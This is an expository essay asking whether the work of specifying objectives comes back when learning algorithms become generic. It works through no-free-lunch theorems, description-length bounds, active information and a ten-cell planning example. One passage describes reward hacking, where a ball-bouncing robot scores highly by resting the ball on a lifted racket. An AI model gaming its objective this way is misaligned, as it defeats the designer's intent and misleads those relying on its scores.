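# Is specification effort conserved when learning algorithms become simpler?

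## What would it mean for specification effort to be conserved?

In machine learning, people write a way of scoring a program's behaviour, and a procedure adjusts the program until the scores improve, so nobody has to write out what the program should do in every situation. People still have to state what the system should achieve in a form the procedure can use, and that work is specification effort. Over several decades the procedures have become more general, and in some respects simpler, so researchers now run one procedure unchanged on tasks that once needed separate programs. The design work this saves may be gone, or it may come back as work on the scoring.

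The idea that specification effort comes back has no established name and apparently no founding paper. It is a hypothesis one can assemble from work in optimisation theory, evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning, neuroscience and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), most of which addressed other questions.

### The parts of a training set-up

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, explain it with a robot that learns to return a table tennis ball. At each moment the robot is in a state *s*, which covers the position and speed of the ball and of its own joints, and it takes an action *a*, such as a set of motor torques. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, nowadays often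 a neural network. After each step the robot receives a reward *R(s, a)*, a single number that might depend on whether the hit succeeded and how much energy it cost. The environment is whatever the policy acts on: the ball, the table, the physics. The learning algorithm, or optimizer, changes the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards over some number of steps *H*:

$$J = E\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} R_h\right]$$

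An objective is whatever scores behaviour during training, and a reward function is one kind. In evolutionary computation, where the algorithm copies and varies the better of many candidate policies, the objective is called a fitness function. For a language model, it may be a loss (a measure of error that training lowers) or a verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct).

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likens reinforcement learning to a compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run. Reinforcement learning turns a reward into behaviour, and the programmer's main job is to write a reward that faithfully expresses the goal. If this comparison were the whole truth, we would expect all the old programming work to reappear in writing the reward.

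### Why algorithms became generic

Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gives the best-known account of the trend in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods into which researchers had built their own knowledge. In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems with hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and working on it takes time away from methods that scale. He recommends building in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, which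 can find the complexity of the world for themselves.

Sutton's argument concerns knowledge of how to solve a problem. He never discusses who states the goal, and his examples make that easy to overlook. The rules of chess and Go already define winning, so nobody had to design an objective. Speech recognition needed recordings with correct transcripts, which people had to produce. The essay is good evidence that hand-built solutions lost, but it offers hardly any evidence about how the effort of specification changed.

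### Why the saved work might reappear

The suspicion that specification effort is conserved closely matches a saying among interface designers. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early graphical interfaces, formulated it around 1984, and his page *The Law of Conservation of Complexity* gives the wording as "Every application has an inherent amount of irreducible complexity." The only open question is whether the user, the application developer or the platform developer has to deal with it. A driver with a satnav doesn't have to plan a route because programmers did other work beforehand.

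The same page collects later versions of the law, which disagree with each other. The software architects Dino Esposito and Andrea Saltarello wrote in 2008 that total complexity is "always constant". Eachan Fletcher claimed only, in a blog post that year, that a system has a minimum amount of complexity that nobody can remove. The same ambiguity arises when we apply the idea to machine learning.

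People who build learning systems report something like Tesler's shift. According to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), engineers tune the gains of a classical controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, but with a learned controller they redesign the reward instead. Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010), in *Outlining a Practitioner's Guide to Fitness Function Design*, call the fitness function the main point where a problem's specifications enter an evolutionary algorithm, and often a bottleneck. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone sees a similar division in the brain, between a fairly uniform learner and elaborate innate training signals.

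Still, Tesler's law is a designer's rule of thumb with no unit of complexity and no measurements, so it can suggest where to look but can't count as evidence. It also doesn't account for people taking on harder tasks when their tools improve. In a 1998 column, the interface designer Bruce Tognazzini observed that when roads get faster, people move further from work, so their commute takes as long as before. He expected that people would likewise take on harder tasks when software made their current ones easier. If reward design is as laborious today as controller design was in 1990, that may be because today's robots do more, so any fair test has to hold the task fixed.

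### One robot, tuned by hand and then evolved

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, held the task fixed in a case small enough to analyze in detail. They built eight robots, each with two light sensors and two motors, and put them in a 130 by 200 cm pen with a lamp in the middle. A robot had to reach the lamp from any starting point. Its policy was a network with two inputs, a constant and a bit that was 1 if the left sensor received more light and 0 otherwise. Four weights connected these inputs to the motors, so the policy amounted to two pairs of motor speeds, one for each value of the bit. Each weight was an integer from −8 to 7, which gives 16⁴ = 65,536 possible policies, so specifying one takes 16 bits.

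For the hand-made version, the researchers started from a classic design by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which the robot curves left or right depending on which sensor receives more light. They then tuned the weights and kept the best ones they found. The tuning was fiddly because the robots sampled their sensors slowly. A fast robot would drive too far before detecting that the light had changed sides, so the researchers had to settle for less than full speed.

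In the evolved version, every weight began at zero, which gives no output to the motors. Each robot kept an "energy" count that rose by 127 when the robot reached the light and fell by 1 whenever it broadcast one of its weights to its neighbours. Robots with high energy broadcast more often, and robots with low energy were more likely to overwrite their own weight with one they received, so successful weights spread, with small random changes. Within twenty minutes the population was reaching the light four times a minute, and it later overtook the hand-tuned robots. From six runs of each kind, Watson and colleagues put the probability that evolution did better at 0.935, so it is safer to conclude that evolution did at least as well. In many runs, the robots settled on always turning in one direction and varying only the radius of the loop. This policy looks worse, but it probably did well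 because it tolerated higher motor speeds.

Nobody worked out the steering, but the researchers supplied a good deal else. Task knowledge is information about one task or its solution that a designer builds in. It can go in five places.

| Place | What it held for the evolved robots |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, including the form of the policy | A weight-swapping procedure that would serve other tasks too, but also a network whose one input bit compares left with right, which is much of what steering towards a light requires |
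| Objective | 127 points for reaching the light, nothing for getting closer |
| Environment | A lamp visible from everywhere, an infrared beacon that signals arrival, a built-in routine that sends the robot back to a random spot at the edge, and another that frees it when stuck |
| Data and pretrained knowledge | Nothing |
| Human choice among training runs | Nothing in the averages over six runs; it would enter if someone kept only the best run |

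The objective could be just one line long because the pen was small. A robot moving around in a small pen reaches the lamp now and then by chance, and the reset routine gives it another try. In an aircraft hangar, the robot might never have earned the same reward, and the researchers would have needed reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Kober and colleagues make this point about a table tennis robot that earns a reward only for winning a match, and may never do so in its working life. Shaping also combines a statement of the goal with hints about how to reach it in one function, and only the statement of the goal is specification in the strict sense.

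The categories of data and pretrained knowledge are empty for these robots but matter a great deal elsewhere. In *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Shunyu Yao divides reinforcement learning into algorithm, environment and priors (what the system has learned beforehand). Yao argues that the priors from training on language were the missing piece that let one recipe work on software, mathematics and computer use. Yao thinks that with those priors in place, the algorithm may be the most trivial part, and the work shifts from solving problems to defining them.

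The specification effort that people most easily forget is choosing among runs. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes trial and error in one task-specific setting as the common way to find a reward for simulations of human movement. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had language models write the rewards and found that the average candidate failed and that getting a good one took several runs. Someone who discards nine runs and keeps the tenth has added knowledge that appears in neither the code nor the reward.

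### Bits, hours and exactness

"Effort" can mean at least three quantities, and an argument that slides between them will seem to prove more than it does.

One measure of specification effort is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the objective, the policy, or the algorithm. Another is hours of human work. A specification with a short description can still take many hours to find. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses an agent that has to reach a goal while respecting three requirements, such as staying out of lava. Its reward needs one weight per requirement. These three weights take very few bits to write down, but finding values that make the agent both safe and successful can take a long search, and the burden grows with the complexity of the problem.

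Another measure of specification effort is exactness, or how far the objective can stray from what the designer wants before training produces the wrong behaviour. Kober and colleagues mention a robot that had to bounce a ball on a racket, with a reward that depended partly on the distance between the ball and a desired height. Many of the solutions that score well under such a reward just lift the racket with the ball resting on it. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The repair may be one extra term, which adds few bits to the specification and perhaps takes little time to write once somebody has noticed the problem.

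For the light-seeking robots, the answer depends on which quantity is measured. Evolution saved the designers from specifying 16 bits of weights, but the reward rule and reset routine surely take more than that in any ordinary programming language, though with objects this small the choice of language decides the answer. The eight robots and electrified floor must have taken far more hours than tuning four integers would have. Watson and colleagues cite a critique by Maja Mataric and Dave Cliff that raises the question of whether evolving robot controllers yields any net saving of human effort in complex domains. They reply that the interesting problems will soon be too hard to solve by hand. Exactness was hardly a problem for the objective, since a robot that triggers the beacon has reached the light.

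### Simple, generic and strong

In the hypothesis, "simpler" conflates three properties of algorithms. An algorithm is simple if its description is short, generic if people use it unchanged on many tasks, and strong if it is good at finding high scores. Trying policies at random is simple and generic, but far too weak for large problems. The 1997 chess machine was strong and, by Sutton's account, simpler in approach than its rivals, but it used special hardware and software for chess. The software that trains a large language model is generic and strong, but it has many lines of code.

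Each property could affect specification differently. A generic algorithm contains no knowledge of the particular task, so any that the task requires must come from elsewhere. A strong algorithm may need fewer hints because it can find a rare reward unaided, but it may also be better at finding the flaws in a careless objective. Shortness alone has no obvious consequence for the person writing the reward. Most of the evidence that people might cite for the hypothesis is about algorithms becoming generic.

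### Four claims and what would refute them

**Strict conservation** holds that each unit of work saved on the algorithm is added to the objective. It is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, since it would fail if people in even one case switched to a more generic algorithm, kept the task and performance the same, and put less total work into the algorithm and objective. One reason to doubt it is that, according to Kober and colleagues, specifying a reward is often dramatically simpler than specifying the behaviour, even though a good reward can be surprisingly hard to define. Another is that a thousand projects can reuse the work put into one generic algorithm, and strict conservation would require all thousand objectives to take more work to compensate.

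The **floor** is the more modest claim that some task knowledge has to come from somewhere, and that no algorithm can reduce the amount to zero. A counterexample would be a system that reliably does what people want on a new task although nothing in its algorithm, objective, environment, data or selection favours that behaviour over the alternatives. If task knowledge is measured in bits, such a system seems close to impossible. The no-free-lunch theorems, which concern the performance of algorithms averaged over all possible problems, make part of the reason precise. This makes the claim safe, but the floor might be very low. The claim is riskier if the measure is hours of human work, because it would fail if the hours per new task kept shrinking towards zero as systems reused what they had learned before.

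**Relocation** is the claim that knowledge removed from the algorithm reappears in another of the five places, though not necessarily in the objective or in the same amount. The evolved robots fit this claim because the designers no longer wrote a steering rule, but a beacon and a reset routine were added to the pen. A full accounting of some task would count against the claim if it showed that work on the algorithm fell and none of that work moved to the other four places. The accounting has to fix the list of places in advance. Otherwise, a defender can always propose another place where the missing effort might have gone, and the claim can't be tested.

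Last, there may be **no regular relation** between specification effort and the simplicity of the algorithm. As algorithms become more generic, specification might take less effort on some tasks and more on others, for task-specific reasons. A steady pattern across many tasks would refute this, provided that every comparison measured the same quantity and held task and performance fixed. Specification effort could still have a floor, since it could vary unpredictably above a minimum.

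## Do the no-free-lunch theorems imply conservation?

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that if a learning algorithm performs better than chance in some situations, it must perform worse than chance in others, and that the gains and losses are equal. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for algorithms that search for high or low scores. These theorems do not prove that specification effort is conserved, because they concern an algorithm's performance averaged over every possible task, while strict conservation concerns the work of setting up a single task. They do lend some support to the floor, the weaker claim that some task knowledge always has to come from somewhere.

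### A proof with eight cases

Schaffer's law is about generalisation, meaning accuracy on inputs outside the training data. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and the correct label of each is 0 or 1. A target is a full set of correct labels, so there are 2³ = 8 possible targets. The learner receives the labels of A and B and must predict the label of C.

One sensible-looking rule predicts the shared label if A and B agree, and 0 if they don't. A contrary rule always predicts the opposite.

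| Target (labels of A, B, C) | Sensible rule predicts | Contrary rule predicts | Which rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Sensible |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrary |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Sensible |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrary |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Sensible |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrary |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrary |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Sensible |

Both rules, like every other rule, are right for four of the eight targets. Once the learner has the labels of A and B, only two targets remain possible, and they differ in the label of C, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them. There are four possible pairs of labels for A and B, so any rule is right four times. If we score a rule on each target by its accuracy minus the 1/2 expected by chance, its scores are +1/2 on four targets and −1/2 on the other four, which add up to zero.

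Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, state the general version. Take a finite number *m* of possible inputs, two possible labels, and a training sample *S* of *n* < *m* labelled inputs. Average over all learning situations *D* with a uniform distribution *U*, which makes none of them more probable than another. Then every algorithm *A* has the same expected error on inputs outside the sample:

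$$E_{D \sim U,\; S \sim D^n}\left[L_{D \setminus S}(A(S))\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

AIhub's *a first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes a related, exact law for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples. A kernel breaks any function down into a fixed set of basic patterns, and the learnability of all the patterns adds up to the number of training examples. For a given number of examples, a kernel that learns smooth patterns better therefore has to learn some other patterns worse. This too is a trade between things to learn, not between the algorithm and the objective.

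### What the search theorem leaves out

Wolpert and Macready's setting looks closer to the hypothesis because it includes an objective. There is a finite set *X* of candidate solutions, and an objective *f* gives each candidate a score from a finite set *Y*, which makes |*Y*| to the power |*X*| possible objectives. An algorithm *a* tests candidates one at a time, and the scores so far determine which new one it tests next. Write *d* for the list of scores after *m* different candidates. For any two algorithms,

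$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores, which excludes running time, therefore has the same average for both. If the aim is to find the highest score, an algorithm that moves towards higher scores does no better, on this average, than one that moves towards lower ones.

The objective appears in this equation only as a variable to sum over, so nobody has to specify it. The equation has no term for the length of the objective, the length of the algorithm or the hours people spend working on either. Averaged over all objectives, a thousand-line optimizer does no better than random search, so simplifying it loses no performance. The theorem therefore doesn't support the hypothesis's starting assumption, that simplifying an algorithm causes a loss that something else has to make up for.

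The theory is more informative about why some algorithms succeed on the tasks people actually have. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the probability that an algorithm reaches performance *φ* as a sum:

$$P(\varphi \mid a, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D(f, \varphi, a, m)$$

Here *P(f)* is the probability that objective *f* comes up in the world where people use the algorithm. For a deterministic algorithm, *D* is 1 if the algorithm reaches *φ* on that objective and 0 otherwise. So an algorithm does well overall only if it does well on the objectives that come up often. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Decades of research have presumably produced algorithms that match the versions of the problem that researchers care about. Wolpert and Macready add that even when problems have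 structure, a good match is luck unless someone knows what the structure is and chooses the algorithm to fit it.

The no-free-lunch theorems come close to implying a minimum amount of specification effort. An algorithm that beats chance must match its tasks, and designers often create that match by using what they know. But we can't infer from the theorems how much work it took to acquire that knowledge, or whether designers must repeat the work for the next task.

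### Which worlds belong in the average

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted Schaffer's proof but questioned its relevance. They argued that a sum that counts every target equally matters only in a uniformly random universe. If we weight targets by their probability, performance is conserved only when the probabilities have certain symmetries, and there is no reason to assume they do.

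A modest change in the probabilities of the eight targets is enough to break the law. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The sensible rule is now right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the contrary rule with probability 1/3.

Wolpert answers this kind of objection by arguing that an uneven world could just as easily favour the contrary rule. If we average over all possible distributions *P(f)* instead of over all objectives, the algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same problem then arises for distributions, since one can ask why they should all count equally, and that Wolpert has never justified the uniform weighting. Their reply is the stronger argument on the question of specification effort, because under uniform weighting no amount of data would improve a prediction, and people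 who build learning systems plainly don't work in such a world. Wolpert also warns against reading the theorems as an endorsement of the uniform distribution.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that real data are more compressible than random data. Almost all random strings of bits are incompressible, and at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. A network that predicts labels well can compress them, because one can store the network and the corrections it needs instead of the labels. For two standard sets of photographs and most of the tables the researchers tried, the network and corrections together took up much less space than the raw list of labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

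Neural networks were also biased towards simplicity. Language models, even untrained ones with random weights, gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate. The researchers also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and trained vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure to exploit, the researchers could still prove that the networks would generalise.

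This weakens the case for strict conservation, because the same preference for simple solutions helps with airline delays, photographs and text, so designers don't have to specify it again for each task. However, all the prediction tasks came with labels. A preference for simplicity helps a learner extend labels to new cases, but many functions are simple, and somebody still has to indicate which one people want.

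### Supplying the bias as an input

A preference for simplicity is an example of inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training data. Every learner needs a bias because, as the proof with eight targets shows, the labels of A and B alone can't determine the label of C.

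Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the bias can come from outside the algorithm. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to what they call data-only algorithms, which turn data directly into predictions and so must contain their own bias. But many standard algorithms require a second input, a model, which may be a set of candidate solutions or a set of prior probabilities.

Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which takes a set *F* of candidate classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose A and B are both labelled 0. If *F* contains 000 and 111, the algorithm picks 000 and predicts 0 for C. If *F* contains 001 and 110, it picks 001 and predicts 1. The procedure and the data are the same in both cases, so the user's choice of *F* determines the prediction.

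The guarantees for such an algorithm are relative to *F*. With *n* independent training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in *F* by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

For a thousand candidates and a thousand examples, that is about 6 percentage points, and a million candidates would raise it only to about 8. But the best classifier in *F* may be useless. Its quality depends on whoever chose *F*, and the algorithm can't change it.

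This is the closest learning theory comes to saying that knowledge moves out of an algorithm when the algorithm becomes generic. It fits the relocation claim, but the knowledge doesn't go into the objective, which in the example is the number of errors whichever *F* the user supplies. It goes into *F*, a set of candidate solutions. Of the five places where task knowledge can go, *F* belongs with the form of the policy, right next to the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also don't claim that the amount of knowledge stays the same, and bounds on description length for a single task are more informative about that question. They concede, too, that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning, which produces most current systems.

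### How many bits of bias a task needs

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, put a number on the bias that a task requires. They start from a broad space of models, consider those that fit the training data, and ask what fraction of them also gets an error of at most *ε* on test data. The required bias is the negative logarithm of this fraction:

$$I(\varepsilon) = -\log_2 P(\text{test error} \le \varepsilon)$$

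Among the eight targets, half of those that fit the labels of A and B also give the correct label for C, so the task needs one bit.

For real tasks, the fraction is usually far too small to measure by sampling models and counting the good ones. Boopathy and colleagues instead fitted a chi-squared curve to the test errors of a sample of models and used its extreme tail to estimate how rare good models were. They did this for two spaces of models, a very broad space of functions defined by a Gaussian kernel and a space of neural networks with nine layers of 512 units, trained from different random starting points.

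| Task | Bias needed in the kernel space (bits) | Bias needed in the network space (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Telling five written characters apart after one example of each (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

For the digits, choosing a neural network supplies nearly all the bias that a designer would have to add in the kernel space. This choice helps much less with the written characters, because a plain network has no built-in bias toward comparing a new character with the five examples.

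The exact figures are not very reliable. An estimate of 2,568 bits means that one model in 2²⁵⁶⁸ is good enough, and no experiment can check a fitted curve that far into its tail. An earlier upper bound for the digits, by some of the same researchers, was about 10¹⁶ bits. The estimates also depend on which error rate counts as success and on the space of models.

Even exact figures would measure how rare good solutions are, not how hard it is to specify one. "Use a neural network" is a very short instruction, yet if we compare the two columns directly, it reduces the bias required for the digits task by about 2,500 bits. It also reduces the bias required for the other three tasks. A task can therefore require a lot of bias that takes little effort to specify.

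### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, used a similar number to measure how much problem-specific information a successful search contains. They argue that a search can beat blind search on average only by exploiting such information, either about the target or about the structure of the space. If blind search finds the target with probability *p* and the assisted search finds it with probability *q*, the "active information" is

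$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

Their argument fits some programs very well. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote one that starts with random letters and breeds them into a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", by keeping the strings with the most correct letters. According to *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), a commentary on Dembski and Marks, random typing would need about 10⁴⁰ tries and one version of the program needs about 728, which gives about 124 bits of active information. The evolutionary algorithm is generic, so those bits come from the fitness function, into which the programmer wrote the entire phrase. The phrase has 28 characters from an alphabet of 27, so it takes 133 bits to write down.

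*Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (Erik, 2007) describes Dembski as one of the most influential figures in the intelligent design movement, which holds that life shows evidence of a designer. The movement still uses the idea. ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) presents it as a law that information in a search always comes from existing sources. Most critics were responding to the idea's use in intelligent design, but their objections also matter for machine learning.

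Active information is measured relative to blind search, in which every outcome is equally likely. With another baseline, the same search would have a different amount of active information. *Häggström: Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007) reported an exchange in which the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that this uniform distribution is itself a modelling assumption. Rao and colleagues found the same difficulty in Schaffer's law.

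Active information also increases with the number of guesses, even when the search uses no knowledge of the problem. A search that makes 1,024 different guesses is 1,024 times as likely to succeed as a blind search that makes one, so it has ten bits of active information.

The bits also needn't come from a person, which matters more for specification effort. The 2009 commentary observes that in Dembski and Marks's picture, the information lies in the shape of the fitness surface, meaning how fitness changes between neighbouring candidates. Dawkins wrote his surface by hand. But when a robot learns to walk, physics often ensures that a small change of gait makes a small difference to its speed, so a person who writes "reward speed" benefits from this regularity without having to describe it.

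A natural reply is that someone still had to find a search that suits the problem. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, try to measure the information needed to do so, and Montañez (2017), in *Why Machine Learning Works*, proves a related bound that doesn't assume a uniform distribution over real problems. If a search succeeds with probability *p* on average over a set of problems, it can succeed with probability *q* or more on at most a fraction *p/q* of them. With *p* = 1/1,024 and *q* = 1/2, at most one problem in 512 is that favourable. Singling out such a problem takes at least nine bits, which is also the search's advantage over chance, log₂(*q/p*). Montañez concludes that, in general, finding a problem that gives an algorithm *b* bits of advantage takes at least *b* bits of information.

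This is the best theoretical case for a floor, and the bound can apply to people who choose an objective, since Montañez counts objective functions among the sources of information that guide a search. But the bound counts favourable problems without weighting them by how often they occur. Montañez accepts that an algorithm can have a net advantage if the world is biased towards problems that suit it, and the compressible datasets of Goldblum and colleagues suggest that the world is often biased in this way for neural networks. In that case, many of the *b* bits already come from the world, so nobody has to put them into the objective.

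## Can complexity be moved between the algorithm and the objective?

Complexity can move between the algorithm and the objective, in some cases with almost no overhead, but the total isn't fixed. Description length sets a minimum for the combined complexity of everything that goes into a training run. Most runs probably use far more than this minimum, so a designer can often simplify the algorithm without adding complexity elsewhere.

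### A bound for a single training run

Write *K(x)* for the description length of *x*, the length in bits of its shortest program. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over many tasks, *K* applies to one object at a time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a basic property of it. If a deterministic procedure *f* turns *x* into *f(x)*, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

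where the constant *c* depends on the programming language but not on *x*.

A training run is a deterministic procedure if we count the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its apparently random choices, as one of the inputs. The same algorithm, objective, environment, data and seed then give the same policy every time. So one way to print the policy is a program that contains the shortest descriptions of those five things, followed by a brief instruction to run the algorithm on the other four and print the result. A shorter program for the policy may exist, but the shortest one can't be longer than this. Therefore

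$$K(\text{policy}) \le K(\text{algorithm}) + K(\text{objective}) + K(\text{environment}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{random seed}) + c$$

The terms roughly match the five places where task knowledge can go. Human choice among training runs enters through the seed. If someone numbers the seeds of 1,024 runs and keeps the best run, identifying its seed takes ten bits. The environment term is the length of the simulator's program, if there is a simulator. Nobody has a program for the real world, but for a physical robot, the sensor readings recorded during training can take its place.

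The bound sets a minimum for the sum on the right, *K(policy)* minus the constant, but no maximum. Suppose, ignoring the constant, that a policy has a description length of 1,000 bits and the inputs add up to 5,000. The designer might find an algorithm that is 3,000 bits shorter and produces the same policy, with nothing added to the other terms. If the inputs add up to exactly 1,000 bits, any bits removed from the algorithm must be added to the other terms. In general, if the inputs exceed the minimum by *s* bits and the algorithm shrinks by *k* bits, the other terms together must grow by at least *k* − *s* bits.

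Even a tight bound doesn't mean that the missing bits must come from the objective, since the environment, the data or the seed could supply them. The bound also assumes that the policy stays the same, but a fair test of the hypothesis only has to hold the task and the performance fixed. Many different policies may do a task equally well, so the lower bound for a task is the description length of the simplest policy that does it well enough. A new algorithm may find a simpler policy than the old one did.

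Dawkins's program for breeding a line from *Hamlet*, whose fitness function contains the whole phrase, is nearly tight because it has essentially no data or environment. Most modern training runs are probably far from tight, because so much of the information in their data never reaches the policy. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks on small greyscale images, they estimated that over 99% of the information in the images, such as the exact brightness of each pixel, was random to the networks. All of it counts towards *K(data)*. Nobody can calculate exactly how far a given run is from the floor, because no program can compute *K* for every object.

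### How much a short algorithm can contribute

The computer scientist Thomas English, in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, proved a limit on what the algorithm itself can add. The setting is much like that of Wolpert and Macready's search theorem. Write the scores of all the candidates in a row as a string *x*. A search program *p* reads them one at a time, choosing each by what it has read so far, and the scores in the order of reading form a second string, *y*. English calls his result the conservation of algorithmic information:

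$$|K(x) - K(y)| \le K(p) + c$$

To prove it, he first notes that anyone who has *p* and *x* can get *y* by running *p* on *x*. Since no two strings produce the same *y*, anyone who has *p* and *y* can also recover *x* by running *p* on every possible string until one produces *y*. So for someone who already has *p*, the strings *x* and *y* are equally complex, give or take a constant. Any difference between *K(x)* and *K(y)* must come from information that *x* or *y* shares with *p*, and that can't exceed the information in *p*.

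For example, take 1,024 scores that are each 0 or 1 and follow no pattern, so that *x* has a description length of about 1,024 bits. A perfect optimizer would read all the ones before any of the zeros, so its *y* would be a block of ones followed by a block of zeros. Describing *y* takes only about ten bits, enough to specify where the first block ends. The program must then be roughly 1,000 bits long, because it has to contain, in effect, a list of where the ones are. A short, generic program can be this successful only if the scores follow a pattern.

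This formalizes the idea that a generic algorithm contributes little knowledge of any particular task. It doesn't imply that a shorter algorithm needs a longer objective, because in English's setting the objective is *x*, which is the same whichever program reads it.

English also found that good performance may require no knowledge. If the scores have no pattern, good ones are scattered throughout the candidates and almost any search soon finds one. With 2³² candidates, all but 0.0045% of the possible orders for examining them reach one of the best 0.001% of scores within the first million candidates. The hardest objectives are the simplest ones that aren't constant, which give one candidate a good score and all the others the same bad score. Such an objective takes only about 32 bits to specify, enough to identify the good candidate, but any search program has to examine half of the candidates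 on average. Similarly, a reward given only at the goal can be very short to specify but very hard to learn from when the learner has to find the goal by chance.

### Ten cells and a planner

A small example shows complexity moving between the algorithm and the objective. A robot has to reach a certain cell in a building with ten cells. In each cell it can go north, south, east or west. It already has a map, so nobody needs to describe the building.

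One way to specify the task is to write the policy as a table with one action for each cell. Each action takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the table takes 20 bits. The other way is to name the goal cell, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and let a planner find the shortest route. Suppose the planner, which works for any goal cell on any map, takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code.

For one task, the planner is a terrible bargain. But the designer writes it only once, while every new task needs a new table. The planner becomes the shorter option when the number of tasks *n* satisfies

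$$1000 + n \log_2 10 < 20n, \quad \text{so} \quad n > \frac{1000}{20 - 3.32} \approx 59.95$$

| Number of tasks | Policy tables (bits) | Planner and goal cells (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,003 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 1,199 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4,322 |

This assumes that each task comes with a new map. A single map has only ten possible goals, so a designer could write all ten tables in 200 bits and never need a planner. The size of the building also matters, because with 505 cells a table takes 1,010 bits, and the planner is slightly shorter even for the first task.

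If the designer replaces the planner with a trivial program that looks up actions in a table, the algorithm becomes much simpler, and what people have to specify for each task grows from 3.3 bits to 20. The hypothesis predicts an effect in this direction. But the change removes almost 1,000 bits from the algorithm once and adds 16.7 bits to every task. Over 1,000 tasks, the total for the algorithm and the task specifications is more than four times as large with the table as with the planner. Strict conservation would require the two totals to be equal, so it is false, at least when the measure is bits.

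A goal cell takes few bits to name because it selects one of only ten policies, out of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible tables. A designer who wants the robot to patrol in a loop or avoid the kitchen can't specify that with a goal cell. To be able to get every possible table from the planner, the designer would need a different objective for each one, and there aren't enough strings shorter than 20 bits to encode them all. So for arbitrary behaviour, the objective has to be about as long as the policy. It can be shorter when the desired behaviour is simple to describe once a planner is available, as most of what people want from robots presumably is.

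An objective can even be longer than the policy. Suppose the robot has no planner and just steps to whichever neighbouring cell has the highest reward. It will still reach the goal if the designer gives each cell a reward that falls with its distance from the goal. In a connected building with ten cells, each distance is a number from 0 to 9, so writing out all ten takes about 33 bits, which is 13 more than the policy table. A program could instead use the map and the goal's location to calculate the distances, but it would do most of what the planner did, so most of the planner would have moved into the objective.

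### One policy, many ways to split it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether an AI system that watches a person's behaviour can work out what the person wants. In their model, a person has a reward function *R*, which captures what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The AI system sees only the policy, *p(R)*, and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

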